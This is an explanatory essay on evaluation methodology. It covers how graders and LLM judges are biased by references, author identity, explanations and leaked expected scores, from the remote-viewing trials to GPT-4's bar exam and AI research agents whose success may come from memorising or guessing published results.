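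Marks attributes the result to favourite answers. The descriptions tended to resemble opals and salt whatever the target was. These two minerals were the targets in ten trials, which produced five of the eight hits (a 50% hit rate). In the other 23 trials, eight descriptions (35%) still fitted opals or salt best. Marks compares the two percentages, but the 35% counts a match to either mineral, while the 50% counts only matches to the correct one. If opals and salt were equally common as targets and as matches, and the other minerals took equal turns as targets, shuffling the targets would give about four hits, so favourites alone do not easily explain eight.

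Marks has better evidence in the judges' rankings. Opals and salt had an average rank of 2.80 when they were the target and 2.96 when they were not, so the descriptions barely distinguished the two cases. He also points out that the paper gives results for only 6 of its 12 participants, and nobody can correct for the missing results without knowing what they were. A permutation test on the full data would at least have measured the effect of the favourites. The same test would measure the effect of a language model's default guesses about its own internal state.

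### How blinded judges could learn the answer

*Information transmission in remote viewing experiments* (Marks and Kammann, 1978) reports a failed attempt to replicate the SRI experiments and suggests why SRI had succeeded. The transcripts contained remarks, such as "second place of the day", that revealed the order of the sessions. According to Marks, SRI had also given its judge, Arthur Hastings, the list of Price's sites in the order of the visits. Puthoff denied this in a 1978 letter but conceded it in 1980, calling it an error. A judge with an ordered list and enough such remarks could match transcripts to sites without using any of the descriptions.

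Marks tested this on Price's transcripts and on those of Hella Hammid, a photographer and the subject of SRI's next series. He had access to six of Hammid's nine transcripts and found 24 cues in them. He gave three judges in New Zealand only these cues, the lists of sites and the map that Hastings had received. Two of the transcripts came from the same day, and in one Hammid recalled the traveller's parting words, "I'll see you in church", so one judge assigned that transcript to the church and the other transcript to the merry-go-round. A third transcript mentioned the pumpkin field as already visited, which helped to place the remaining four.

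Knowing even part of the order helps a judge a lot. Suppose a judge can only sort six transcripts into three pairs and link each pair to the right two sites. If the judge then guesses within each pair, they will get three matches right on average, instead of one, and all six right one time in eight, instead of one in 720.

Using only the cues in Hammid's transcripts, the three New Zealand judges had rank totals of 10, 8 and 8, where random ranking would average 21. Hastings, who had the full descriptions, scored 9. Judges who used only the cues in Price's transcripts were also as accurate as Hastings. We can't tell from these results whether Hastings relied on the cues. But since the cues alone produce equally good scores, his scores are not evidence that the descriptions contained information about the sites.

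SRI's defenders answered with a new test. *Information Transmission in Remote Viewing Experiments*, a draft reply by Puthoff and Targ (1979), includes a letter by the psychologist Charles Tart, who had removed every phrase he thought might reveal the order of Price's sessions. He shuffled the transcripts and sites separately and gave them to a new judge, who rated the correct transcript highest at seven of the nine sites.

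Tart had chosen this judge by having her match five transcripts from another SRI series in a trial. She matched all five, and Tart disqualified a second candidate who matched one, the number expected by chance. Choosing a skilled judge does no harm if the transcripts contain no cues, because nobody can match uninformative text to randomly ordered sites better than chance. If cues remain, however, the trial may select the person who is best at using them. Marks and Christopher Scott examined the transcripts after SRI released them in 1985 and reported that Tart had failed to remove all the cues.

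Marks and Kammann had run their own test on five of Price's transcripts with the cues removed, and their two judges scored at chance. Tart objected that the judges might have lacked skill or motivation. The test was also too small to settle much. A judge who assigns five transcripts to five sites at random gets three or more right about 9% of the time, so only a perfect score would have been convincing.

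The SRI judges were formally blind, since nobody told them which transcript belonged to which site, but the materials could still contain clues to the correct matches. AI evaluations can have the same problem if outputs carry timestamps or running numbers and the references appear in the order of the tests. Shuffling the references for a permutation test does not correct for these clues, because they raise the score of only the real pairings. A team can check for such clues as Marks did, by removing the descriptive text, giving a judge everything else, and seeing whether the judge still beats chance.

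## What happens when graders of AI answers see the reference or know the author?

The judges in the remote-viewing tests picked up clues that nobody meant to give them. Graders of AI answers often get such information openly. They may have run the experiment themselves, or their instructions may include the reference, the author's name or an expected score. Some of this information makes their grades more accurate, while the rest only biases the grades towards what the graders already know.

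### GPT-4's bar exam essays

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Half of the marks are for multiple-choice questions, and the other half are for six essays and two longer written tasks. Katz and colleagues, who ran the simulation and described it in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, graded the written answers themselves.

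Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, checked both halves of the exam. He gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice questions in 50 trials, and it answered 75.6% correctly on average, compared with 75.7% in the original trials. An official key determines which answers are right, so the score does not depend on who marks them.

The written half of the bar exam has no answer key. Katz and colleagues reported a score of 140 out of 200 for GPT-4, and Martínez lists several ways their grading departed from official practice. Official graders receive standard training and follow a rubric for each essay. They also grade 30 practice essays blind before they start, to check that they give similar essays the same score. Katz and colleagues reported no rubric. They compared GPT-4's essays with "representative good answers" from Maryland, whose examiners describe them as neither average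 passing answers nor necessarily perfect ones. It is unclear what scores those answers had received, so a grader who found GPT-4's essay about as good as one of them could not convert that judgment into a score. The graders were lawyers on the author team with no reported training in bar exam grading, and they did not grade blind at first.

Katz and colleagues also gave "blinded samples" to independent lawyers, whose scores matched or exceeded the team's. This is some evidence that the team had not graded GPT-4 generously. Martínez still doubts the scores because the independent lawyers presumably had no rubric, training or calibration either, so even without knowing who wrote an essay, they may not have known what merits a 4 out of 6.

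Nobody can say how much of the 140 points, if any, came from the lack of blinding, because the authors and the independent lawyers may have differed in strictness as well as in what they knew. The direction of any effect is also uncertain, since a lawyer who distrusts chatbots might mark an essay down on learning that one wrote it. To measure the effect directly, a team would have to mix GPT-4's essays with those of human candidates and tell the graders who wrote a randomly chosen half.

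Martínez has another reason to suspect that 140 is too high. GPT-4 did much worse on other exams that involve writing. For example, OpenAI put it between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on a school exam in English literature. This evidence is only circumstantial, because a literature essay tests different skills from a legal one.

An error in GPT-4's essay score would affect its percentile rank much more than whether it passed. Its total was 298 and most jurisdictions set the pass mark at 270, so it would have passed with an essay score as low as 112. Its essay score of 140 puts it at about the 48th percentile for essays among July test-takers, and at about the 15th among those who passed. Martínez calculates that with nine points fewer it would fall to the 31st percentile among everyone who took the exam in July and below the 5th among those who passed.

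His better-known objection, to the top-10% claim, is about whom OpenAI compared GPT-4 with, and it takes the total of 298 as given. The claim fits results from the February exam in Illinois, when most candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July. The same total is at about the 68th percentile among July candidates and the 62nd among first-time takers. That drop comes entirely from the choice of comparison group, so it doesn't measure the effect of unblinded grading.

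### Human raters who see a reference translation

The bar exam graders knew who wrote the answers and also had model answers. Research on machine translation covers only the effect of seeing a model answer. To rate a translation properly, a person has to know both languages. Researchers often avoid this requirement by giving raters a human translation and asking how well the machine's version matches it, which anyone who reads the target language can do.

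Fomicheva and Specia (2016) report in *Reference bias in monolingual machine translation evaluation* that raters were "strongly biased" by the reference translation, and they call this a serious problem. This is probably because raters favour wording that resembles the reference. Suppose the reference is "The minister resigned on Friday", and one system writes "The minister resigned Friday" while another writes "On Friday the minister stepped down". Both are good translations, but the first is closer to the reference and will probably get the higher score. The reference can therefore raise or lower scores, and it favours systems that happen to write like the person who produced it.

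A year later, Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, looked for the bias again and found no significant evidence of it. They asked crowd workers to rate how much of the meaning each translation conveyed, and used quality controls to filter out careless workers. The filtering might explain the disagreement, because careless raters are more likely to compare words, which is easier than comparing meanings. The bias may also have been present but too small for the study to detect.

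So a reference does not necessarily distort human ratings of free text, but it may still affect a particular team's raters. The team can test this by giving different raters different correct references for the same output. If the scores vary with the reference, its wording is influencing them. Fischhoff's hindsight experiments used a similar design, in which each group of students read a different ending.

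### References improve correctness grading by LLM judges

For questions with one right answer, LLM judges do better with a reference, and the gain is largest where the judge could not have answered the question itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, collected 1,200 answers from six language models to questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Three human analysts labelled each answer as correct or incorrect. In one of the tests, LLM judges saw a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and had to say which was which. These are the results for GPT-4o as the judge, measured by kappa (0 for chance agreement with the human labels, 1 for perfect agreement):

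| What the judge saw | All questions | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Its own answer as the reference | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| A reference written by a person | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The last column matters most for anyone who tests models on hard problems. Without help, the judge was barely better than chance on the questions it could not solve, and its own answers seem to have made it worse. The overall figure of 0.64 doesn't show this because GPT-4o could solve most of the questions.

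A reference can also make up for a weaker judge when the judge grades one answer at a time. Krumdick and colleagues emphasise that the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, given human references, agreed with the analysts better in this setting than GPT-4o did with its own answers as references (0.63 against 0.52). When the judges compared two answers, GPT-4o agreed with the analysts better (0.64 against 0.56).

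References need to be correct, and many are not. The researchers checked 40 reference answers in MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, and found 15 that were wrong or inconsistent. One gives the area of a triangle as 0, with its corners on a straight line, when the area is 3. To measure the effect of such errors, the researchers edited good references so that each led to a wrong answer. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the graders' agreement with the analysts was 0.69 with the good references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the wrong ones. With references taken from unrelated questions, it was 0.50, close to the level with none. References that GPT-4o had written and people had checked scored 0.61, not significantly below the human-written ones, so a reference's correctness seems to matter more than who wrote it.

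The analysts who supplied the "true" labels had also seen the human references, which weakens these results because a judge with the same references would tend to agree with the analysts even where both were wrong. The effect is probably small here, because the researchers checked the new references at least twice and designed the questions to have unambiguous answers. It would be much larger for free text, where a judge and a human who had read the same reference could agree because they shared the same hindsight bias.

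A version of this problem affects *Graders should cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), which argues that LLM judges should receive any information that makes grading easier. One of its tests is RewardBench, where the judge has to pick which of two answers people preferred. Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the right one 88.1% of the time without help and 94.4% of the time with grading guidelines. The chat and safety categories each have five subsets, and a language model wrote the guidelines for each subset after reading 20 rated answers. If those answers came from the test itself, as seems likely, the team had fitted its guidelines to some of the ratings that the judge then had to predict. The leak is probably minor, because the same guidelines had to serve for every question in a subset and the researchers found them generic.

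It may be more serious in their other test, Vibe-Eval, a set of difficult questions about images. The judge's score is its correlation with the average vote of five human graders. According to Zhou and colleagues, a language model turned all the human ratings for each question into guidelines for that question. If the same ratings also went into the average vote, the judge was given a summary of the grades it was scored against. Reference answers do not have this problem, because experts wrote them before any of the ratings existed. They raised the correlation by over 0.20, more than anything else the judge received.

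### When the reference contradicts the judge

LLM judges do not always follow the reference they receive. *Judging Against the Reference* replaced correct references with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by the reference. For instance, if the right answer to a question about a goalkeeper was "Gianluigi Buffon", the judge might receive "Jens Lehmann" as the reference. The judge should then pass an answer naming Lehmann and fail one naming Buffon.

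GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the references were randomly chosen wrong answers. Half of the answers matched the reference, so a judge could score 50% by rejecting everything. The judges mostly failed by rejecting answers that matched the wrong reference. The drop almost disappeared when the wrong reference agreed with what the judge itself would have answered. The judges could therefore follow the instruction to grade by the reference, but often did not when the reference conflicted with what they had learned in training.

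The results differ greatly between models, although the paper describes the weakness as general. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four question sets. On the science questions, one version of Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points, and another that reasons at length before answering lost 13.8. A model's size did not predict how well it followed the reference. Changes to the prompt, such as more detailed instructions, did not solve the problem.

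These findings seem to contradict those of Krumdick and colleagues, whose judges relied too much on wrong references. The two results are consistent if a judge tends to accept an answer only when it matches both the reference and the answer the judge would have given. A wrong reference then leads the judge to reject right answers because they contradict the reference, and wrong answers because they contradict the judge's own, so a bad reference mostly makes judges too strict.

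A judge is sometimes right to overrule a reference. If it correctly calculates a triangle's area as 3, it should ignore a reference that gives 0, and Krumdick and colleagues saw a few judges do this. But a judge that relies on its own knowledge will also reject correct answers that are surprising or newer than its training data. To avoid leaving this decision to the judge, a team can first check its references, then test whether the judge follows them by deliberately altering the references for a few questions.

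Adding a reference can also make judging worse when the judge already has a better source. Kumar and colleagues, whose results on news summaries came up earlier, found that when judges were given the original article, a much larger share of their complaints about a summary pointed at real errors. Adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that increase. One plausible reason is that the judges treated every difference between the two summaries as a fault, much as a rater might penalise "stepped down" for not being "resigned".

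### Models that grade their own answers

LLM judges can favour their own answers even when nobody tells them who wrote each one, whereas a person usually has to be told the author before it can affect the grade. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted wrong answers more often when the judges had written them. This held for every kind of reference, but the difference was largest when the judge had no reference or had written the reference itself.

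The judge could be favouring its own answers, perhaps because it prefers their style. Some of the gap could also arise because the judge doesn't know the correct answer. A model that calculates the area of a triangle as 0 will naturally accept "0" as correct, whoever wrote it. Human references narrowed the gap, which fits this second explanation, since a correct reference reveals the mistake without hiding the style. Removing names from the prompt would not help in either case, but using a judge from a different company might, as long as it does not make the same mistakes.

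Zhou and colleagues report that extra information did not reduce this bias, but their measure cannot really show that. It is the share of a judge's grading errors that the judge would also have made by always preferring its own answers. That share was 43.3% without the extra information and 45.5% with it, which would match 13 out of 30 errors and 5 out of 11. If those were the actual counts, errors of this kind fell by more than half, and the share stayed level only because other errors fell by a similar proportion.

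### Explanations attached to answers

Many systems explain their answers, and a judge usually sees the explanation too. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how these explanations affect 14 language models that can read images. Each judge saw a medical image, a chart or another picture, with a question and a proposed answer, and had to accept or reject the answer without a reference. The researchers varied only the explanation. Their main set contained 96 wrong and 84 correct answers.

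| Explanation shown | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Even without an explanation, the judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Any plausible explanation made them more lenient, and arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques worked no better than a plain justification. When a plausible explanation was added to answers that the judges had called "definitely incorrect", they accepted 36% to 39% of them, compared with 10% when the explanation had no content about the question.

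The researchers used signal detection theory to separate two possible effects. One measure, written *d′*, describes how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones. The other, written *c*, describes how strict the judge is. If *W* is the share of wrong answers rejected and *R* the share of correct answers rejected, then

*d′* = *z*(*W*) − *z*(*R*) and *c* = ½[*z*(*W*) + *z*(*R*)]

where *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. Putting the averages from the table into these formulas gives a *d′* of 0.54 without an explanation and 0.61 with a plain justification, which is almost the same. Over the same comparison *c* falls from −0.46 to −0.84. The explanations therefore made the judges more willing to accept an answer without making them clearly better or worse at recognising a good one.

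This kind of change is easy to miss when checking a judge's accuracy. Average accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, because the judges accepted more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. The system's reported score changes much more. If a system is right half the time, judges with these average rates would accept 67% of its answers without explanations and 79% with plain justifications, a gain of 12 points without any improvement in the system.

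Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although GPT-5.6 Luna became more lenient on a separate set of questions. The other four commercial models rejected 4 to 13 percentage points fewer wrong answers, and the open models about 20 points fewer on average. Warning the judges or telling them to solve the problem first gave limited and inconsistent protection. The experiment did not give the judges a reference answer. Having one might well protect them better than a warning does.

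### A judge that knew the human average

In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a less obvious leak in their own evaluation of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others see, want or think. In one test, nine models described what was happening in frames from short silent animations of two triangles. In some, one triangle coaxes, mocks or deceives the other. Psychologists have used these animations for decades and have published average scores for autistic and non-autistic adults.

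Three LLM judges scored each description from 0 to 5 on how far it attributes intentions to the triangles, and from 0 to 3 on how well it fits the story the animators had in mind. The judges did not know which model had written a description. But an audit found that their prompt included an expected score for each animation, such as "Expected Intent: 4-5", which came from the average of 4.3 for adults without autism. The researchers then compared the models' scores with that same average, so the judges had seen the approximate benchmark before scoring.

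To measure the effect, they removed the expected scores and had the same judges regrade the same descriptions. They did this for two versions of the test, one with plain frames and one with numbers showing their order. The table gives the results for the animations about intentions. The last two columns give the distance between the models' average and each human group's average when both scales are plotted on a graph.

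| Frames | Expected scores in the prompt | Average intention score | Distance from adults without autism | Distance from autistic adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Yes | 2.33 | 2.10 | 0.73 |
| Plain | No | 2.25 | 2.18 | 0.79 |
| Numbered | Yes | 2.46 | 1.98 | 0.64 |
| Numbered | No | 2.31 | 2.13 | 0.73 |

The expected scores raised the intention score by 0.08 in one version and 0.15 in the other, closing about 4% and 8% of the gap between the models and the human average of 4.3. The judges did not just copy the number, since they gave averages near 2.4 after reading that they should expect a 4 or 5. The main conclusion held because the models were closer to the autistic group with or without the expected scores. The leak worked against that conclusion by moving the models' scores towards the other group's. If the paper had claimed that models describe the animations like adults without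 autism, the same prompt would have made the claim look stronger.

The re-scoring also shows that comparing medians can miss this kind of bias. The median intention scores were the same with and without the expected scores, because medians of whole-number grades rarely change. Zhang and colleagues also used medians to check whether judges favour models from their own company. Leaving out the 60 of 324 grades in which the judge and the model came from the same family did not change the medians, so they concluded that there was no such bias at that level. But this check would also have missed a bias as large as the one from the expected scores.

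They call the corrected scoring "anchor-blinded", meaning only that the judges no longer saw the expected scores. The judges still knew what type of animation each description was about and what its story was, as the human raters in the original studies had. They need the story to decide whether a description fits it. But they could judge from the text alone how far a description attributes intentions, and knowing that the triangles were supposed to have intentions might raise that score, which the re-scoring did not test.

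People can be influenced in the same way when they check an LLM judge's work. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a blog post, warns against showing people the judge's score and asking them to correct it. It cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024) in which people who saw a system's assessment before making their own usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. High agreement after such a review is therefore poor evidence that the judge is accurate. Reviewers should grade a sample before they see any of the judge's scores.

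### What a grader needs to see

In most of these cases, graders benefit from information that defines a good answer, such as a checked reference, a rubric or a source article. Information that only suggests what score to expect, such as the author's name, the human average or another grader's score, is usually harmful, and graders can do the job without it.

| What the grader has to decide | What to show | What to hide |
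|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer to a question with one right answer is correct | The question and a checked reference | The author, the system's explanation, other graders' scores |
| Whether a summary or translation is faithful | The original text | The author and, where possible, any single reference version |
| How good an essay is | A rubric and practice essays with known scores | The author, other graders' scores |
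| Whether a system's reasoning is sound | The reasoning and a checked solution | The author, other graders' scores |
| How a system compares with people | Whatever the human graders saw | Which outputs are the system's, the human scores |
| Whether an output reveals a hidden answer | The output and a list of options | Which option is right |

For the fifth row, if the human graders knew something that may have biased them, a team has to choose between repeating their procedure, which keeps the scores comparable, and correcting it. Zhang and colleagues repeated it by letting their judges see the type of animation. With an LLM judge, a team can run both versions and report how much the scores differ.

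Explanations are the other difficult case, because graders must read them to judge the reasoning but can judge the answer better without them. A team that wants both grades can have the grader score the answer before seeing the explanation, or use separate sessions of the same LLM judge for the two grades. Both methods require an answer that makes sense on its own, so neither works when the explanation is itself the output, such as when a model describes its reasons or its internal state.

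## When does an AI system's rediscovery of a known result count as success?

Some AI systems now do their own research and produce findings rather than answers to set questions. Developers often test these systems with replication-based evaluation, in which the system investigates a question that people have already answered and a judge compares its finding with theirs. This is convenient because the published literature supplies the reference findings. But a match is evidence of research ability only if the system could not have remembered or easily guessed the published finding, and a mismatch counts against the system only if the published finding is right.

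### An agent that explains circuits

Haklay and colleagues, whose study we discussed earlier for its contaminated agent, tested all of these conditions. Their agent explains circuits, which are sets of model components that together perform a task. One such task is to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the small model GPT-2, researchers traced this ability to 18 attention heads, which are components that copy information from earlier words. They sorted the heads into six groups by role. "Name mover" heads copy the recipient's name to the end of the sentence, while other heads make them less likely to copy the name that occurs twice.

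Haklay and colleagues collected six published analyses of this kind. For each one, they gave the agent the circuit's components and 20 example sentences. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, could look up which words a head attends to and which next word a component's output favours. It could also replace a component's output with the output from a different sentence and see how the model's prediction changed. In each round it read the latest results, wrote several hypotheses and designed new experiments. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

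GPT-5 then judged each explanation by matching it to a published description for that circuit. The agent's model also sorted the components into groups. The researchers scored these groups after aligning them with the published ones in the most favourable way, which raises the score expected by chance. The agent looked competitive with the human experts on these measures, though it did not match them consistently.

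A much simpler system did about as well as the agent. It gave Claude a fixed batch of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one pass. Either the agent's extra experiments added little, or the scoring could not measure what they added. The agent ran sensible checks, such as testing whether a head still worked in sentences about companies instead of people, but these checks don't count when only the final explanations are compared.

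### How far guessing could get

The judge chose from a list of only two to seven descriptions, so even an uninformative explanation would sometimes match. The published groups also differ in size, which helps a system that gives the commonest answer every time. Both rates follow from the published lists:

| Task | Components | Descriptions to choose from | Matches from random picks | Matches from always picking the largest group |
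|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's name, GPT-2 | 18 | 6 | 17% | 22% |
| Recipient's name, Pythia | 14 | 7 | 14% | 29% |
| A year later than the one given | 12 | 2 | 50% | 67% |
| Last letter of an acronym | 8 | 3 | 33% | 50% |
| Colour of an object | 27 | 3 | 33% | 41% |
| Contents of a box | 64 | 4 | 25% | 63% |

In the box task, the model reads which object is in which box and must then name what one box contains. Forty of the 64 heads have the same published label, "value fetcher", meaning they retrieve the right object. A system that called every head a value fetcher would therefore score 63% without examining any of them.

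The components' roles in the task about years are even easier to guess. The circuit has eight attention heads, which find the starting year, and four MLPs, another type of component, which compare numbers. The agent knew which type of component it was studying, so it could have matched all 12 by assuming that heads fetch information and MLPs compute with it.

Haklay and colleagues found direct signs of informed guessing. They asked Claude about the circuit for the box task without giving it any experimental results. Claude replied that it did not recognise the circuit, but its account of how such a circuit would have to work was broadly consistent with the published one. It suggested that the model links each object to its box, looks up the box in question and copies the object. A person might work out the same steps by thinking about the task for a few minutes.

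The researchers acknowledge that their setting may make guessing unusually easy, because the literature documents only a few behaviours. A team can measure how well guessing scores by having the same model write explanations without any experimental results and sending these to the same judge. The agent's research deserves credit only for the improvement over that score.

### When the published label doesn't fit

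Some mismatches suggested errors in the published labels. One head in the Pythia circuit was labeled a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the word (or fragment of a word) just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples from a large collection of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

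The label may still be right, because the original researchers described what the head does in one kind of sentence, and it may do something else in ordinary text. But the agent could lose points for accurately reporting that the pattern was inconsistent.

The 40 value fetchers show the same problem on a larger scale. Using the task's own sentences this time, the researchers recorded how often each head attended most strongly to the correct object across 500 examples. The share ranged from 2% to 90%, and it was below half for 28 of the 40 heads. A head can contribute to the right answer without attending to it most strongly, so the label may still fit some of the 28. But one description for all 40 is a crude reference for judging individual heads.

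An agent can therefore get a low replication score despite good work, or a high one by guessing. These errors may partly cancel in the average, but the score alone doesn't show by how much. Checking the disputed cases against the model, as Haklay and colleagues did, is more informative. For a fair check, a team also has to examine a sample of the agreements, since a wrong label that the agent shares never shows up as a dispute.

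### Memory or evidence?

Claude showed the clearest signs of memorisation on the GPT-2 circuit for recipients' names. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about that circuit without giving it web access or experimental results, and it named the original paper and listed attention heads by layer and number. It put 16 of the 18 heads in the right groups and wrongly added two to one group.

Claude could recite most of the answers, but its ordinary behaviour gave little hint of this. During the analysis it never said that it recognised the task, most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms, and it made mistakes. A team that looked only for copied phrases or suspiciously perfect scores would probably have missed the contamination.

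GPT-5, the judge, could recall parts of the same circuit. This is another possible leak, because the agent's conclusions can name the component, as in "Layer 9, Head 9 identifies and promotes human names". If the judge receives such text unedited, it could match the numbers to those it recalls from the paper and ignore the explanation. Removing the numbers would prevent this.

To find out whether memory explained the agent's success, Haklay and colleagues scrambled its evidence. For every tool, they took the real result, made a randomly rearranged copy and blended the two:

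(1 − *α*) × real result + *α* × rearranged result

The agent saw the true results at *α* = 0 and only scrambled ones at *α* = 1. The accuracy of both systems fell substantially once *α* exceeded 0.7, and repeating the test with other random seeds gave similar trends. Scrambling should have made little difference to an agent that was reciting the paper throughout, so memory alone does not explain the scores.

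Below that level, accuracy barely changed, which is harder to interpret. Suppose a head gives 0.87 of its attention to the right name. At *α* = 0.7, the right name keeps about 0.26, while a randomly chosen word receives about 0.61. The real pattern is hard to see in a single sentence, but an agent that compares ten sentences can still find it if the false peak falls on a different word each time. Memory could also produce the stable scores, and Haklay and colleagues leave both explanations open.

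The drop above 0.7 also doesn't show that the agent would have succeeded without its memory. It was instructed to base its conclusions only on the experimental results, so it may have followed meaningless results even where they contradicted what it remembered. When the results were true, memory could still have helped it choose between plausible interpretations. The cleanest way to test this would be to give the agent a circuit that nobody has published.

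### Scoring groups without a published answer

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no human reference. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping them should leave the model's behaviour largely unchanged. An attention head has one part (KQ) that decides where to look and another (OV) that decides what to write. The researchers swap each part separately between two heads, run 40 examples and measure how far the model's predictions for the next word move. The distance between the heads is

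dist(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½(√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the swap changes nothing and grows as the predictions diverge. A good grouping puts heads with small distances together. The silhouette score summarises this for a whole circuit on a scale from −1 to 1, and is positive when heads tend to be closer to their own group than to the nearest other one.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups, average | Agent's groups, best run |
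|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's name, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Recipient's name, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Last letter of an acronym | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Colour of an object | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Contents of a box | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups scored higher than random ones in every task, but their average score never reached that of the published groups, which is less flattering than "competitive" suggests. This comparison is only as good as its measure, the silhouette score, and even the published groups score barely above zero on the colour task. In four of the five tasks, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree better with the published ones. In the fifth, the Pythia circuit, the two were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement).

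The measure does not score the explanations. An agent could group the name movers correctly and describe them as detecting punctuation, and its score would not change. An agent that recited the published grouping from memory would also score well. The measure covers only attention heads, and all eight heads in the task about years share one label, so it cannot assess that task. The best runs in the last column are the highest-scoring of 15 attempts, so comparing them with a single published grouping favours the agent. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and say it does not solve all the problems they found.

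### Google's AI co-scientist

Testing an AI system on an unpublished finding avoids the problem that it may remember the answer from its training data. Google's AI co-scientist is a group of agents, built on Gemini models, that propose, debate and refine hypotheses. In February 2025 José Penadés and Tiago Costa, microbiologists at Imperial College London, announced that the system had reached a conclusion they had confirmed by experiment but not yet published.

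The microbiologists had found identical stretches of DNA, called cf-PICIs, in different species of bacteria and wanted to know how they got there. These stretches spread by exploiting phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a protein shell that holds its DNA and a tail that injects the DNA into a bacterium. The cf-PICIs encode their own shells but no tails. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the answer, which was that cf-PICIs take tails from diverse phages and so reach more hosts.

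Published accounts give little detail about the information the system received. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, a paper on the system's development, refers to "only minimal background information", and Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* mentions a short prompt. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the microbiologists had withheld their results because of a pending patent, so the system could not have known them.

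But the system received a 2023 paper from Penadés's own group, and this matters more than the length of the prompt. *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023) had already reported that cf-PICIs use only the tails of phages to make infective particles. The tails are therefore an obvious place to look for an explanation of how cf-PICIs enter new species.

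The 2023 paper contained only part of the answer. The group then thought that a cf-PICI could use only tails from a phage infecting the same cell. Their later experiments showed that shells without tails leave the cell and pick up tails outside it, including tails from phages of other species. The published summary of the match covers the use of diverse tails but not this assembly outside the cell, which was arguably the more surprising discovery. A judge with a stricter rule might have required both for a match.

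The paper's authors judged the match, and they knew the answer because they include the two scientists behind the discovery. They also had some stake in the result. Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* says that the researchers are now working with Google to develop the system further. They may still have judged the match correctly, and few people were better qualified to assess the biology. But nobody measured how often independent biologists who read the hypothesis without knowing the result would pick out the same mechanism.

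The ranking counts in the system's favour, because Gottweis and colleagues assessed its five highest-ranked hypotheses and the one that matched was at the top. If each hypothesis had an independent 10% chance of matching, at least one of the five would match 41% of the time, but the top one would match only 10% of the time. The real chance for the top hypothesis is unknown and, given the 2023 paper, could be well above 10%. One way to estimate it would be to give the same material to phage researchers who hadn't heard of the result and count how many ranked borrowed tails first.

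Live Science reports that Penadés, concerned about a possible leak, emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his research, and the company replied that it did not. He has said that all the pieces were already in print separately and that the system put them together. That is a useful skill, but a more modest achievement than the common comparison between two days of computing and ten years of research suggests. Part of those ten years went to experiments, and the system started from a paper that came out of that work. The system may also have succeeded because it overlooked the group's mistaken assumption about tails from the same cell, rather than because it had a reason to reject it.

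He was at least as impressed by the other hypotheses. *ay ay ay ai*, a blog post on microbiology, quotes him as saying that the other four all made sense and that his group was now working on one it had never thought of. "Made sense" is a judgement of plausibility. The experiments on the new idea will be a better test, because their results were not available to the system or its judges when it made the proposal.

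### Predictions of results that nobody has

In a sealed prediction test, the system states what an experiment will show before anyone has run it, and the team seals the prediction and the rule for scoring it. The people who run the experiment don't see the prediction. The system cannot have memorised a result that doesn't exist yet, and the judge cannot reinterpret the prediction to match the result. If the team also seals the list of questions, it cannot report only the one that worked, which remains a risk with a single success like the phage case.

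Sealing predictions doesn't prevent lucky or obvious guesses. If nine in ten drugs would pass a test, a system that always predicts success will be right 90% of the time. The team therefore needs to compare the system's predictions with sealed predictions on the same questions from specialists, a simpler model, or a rule that always gives the most common answer, for example.

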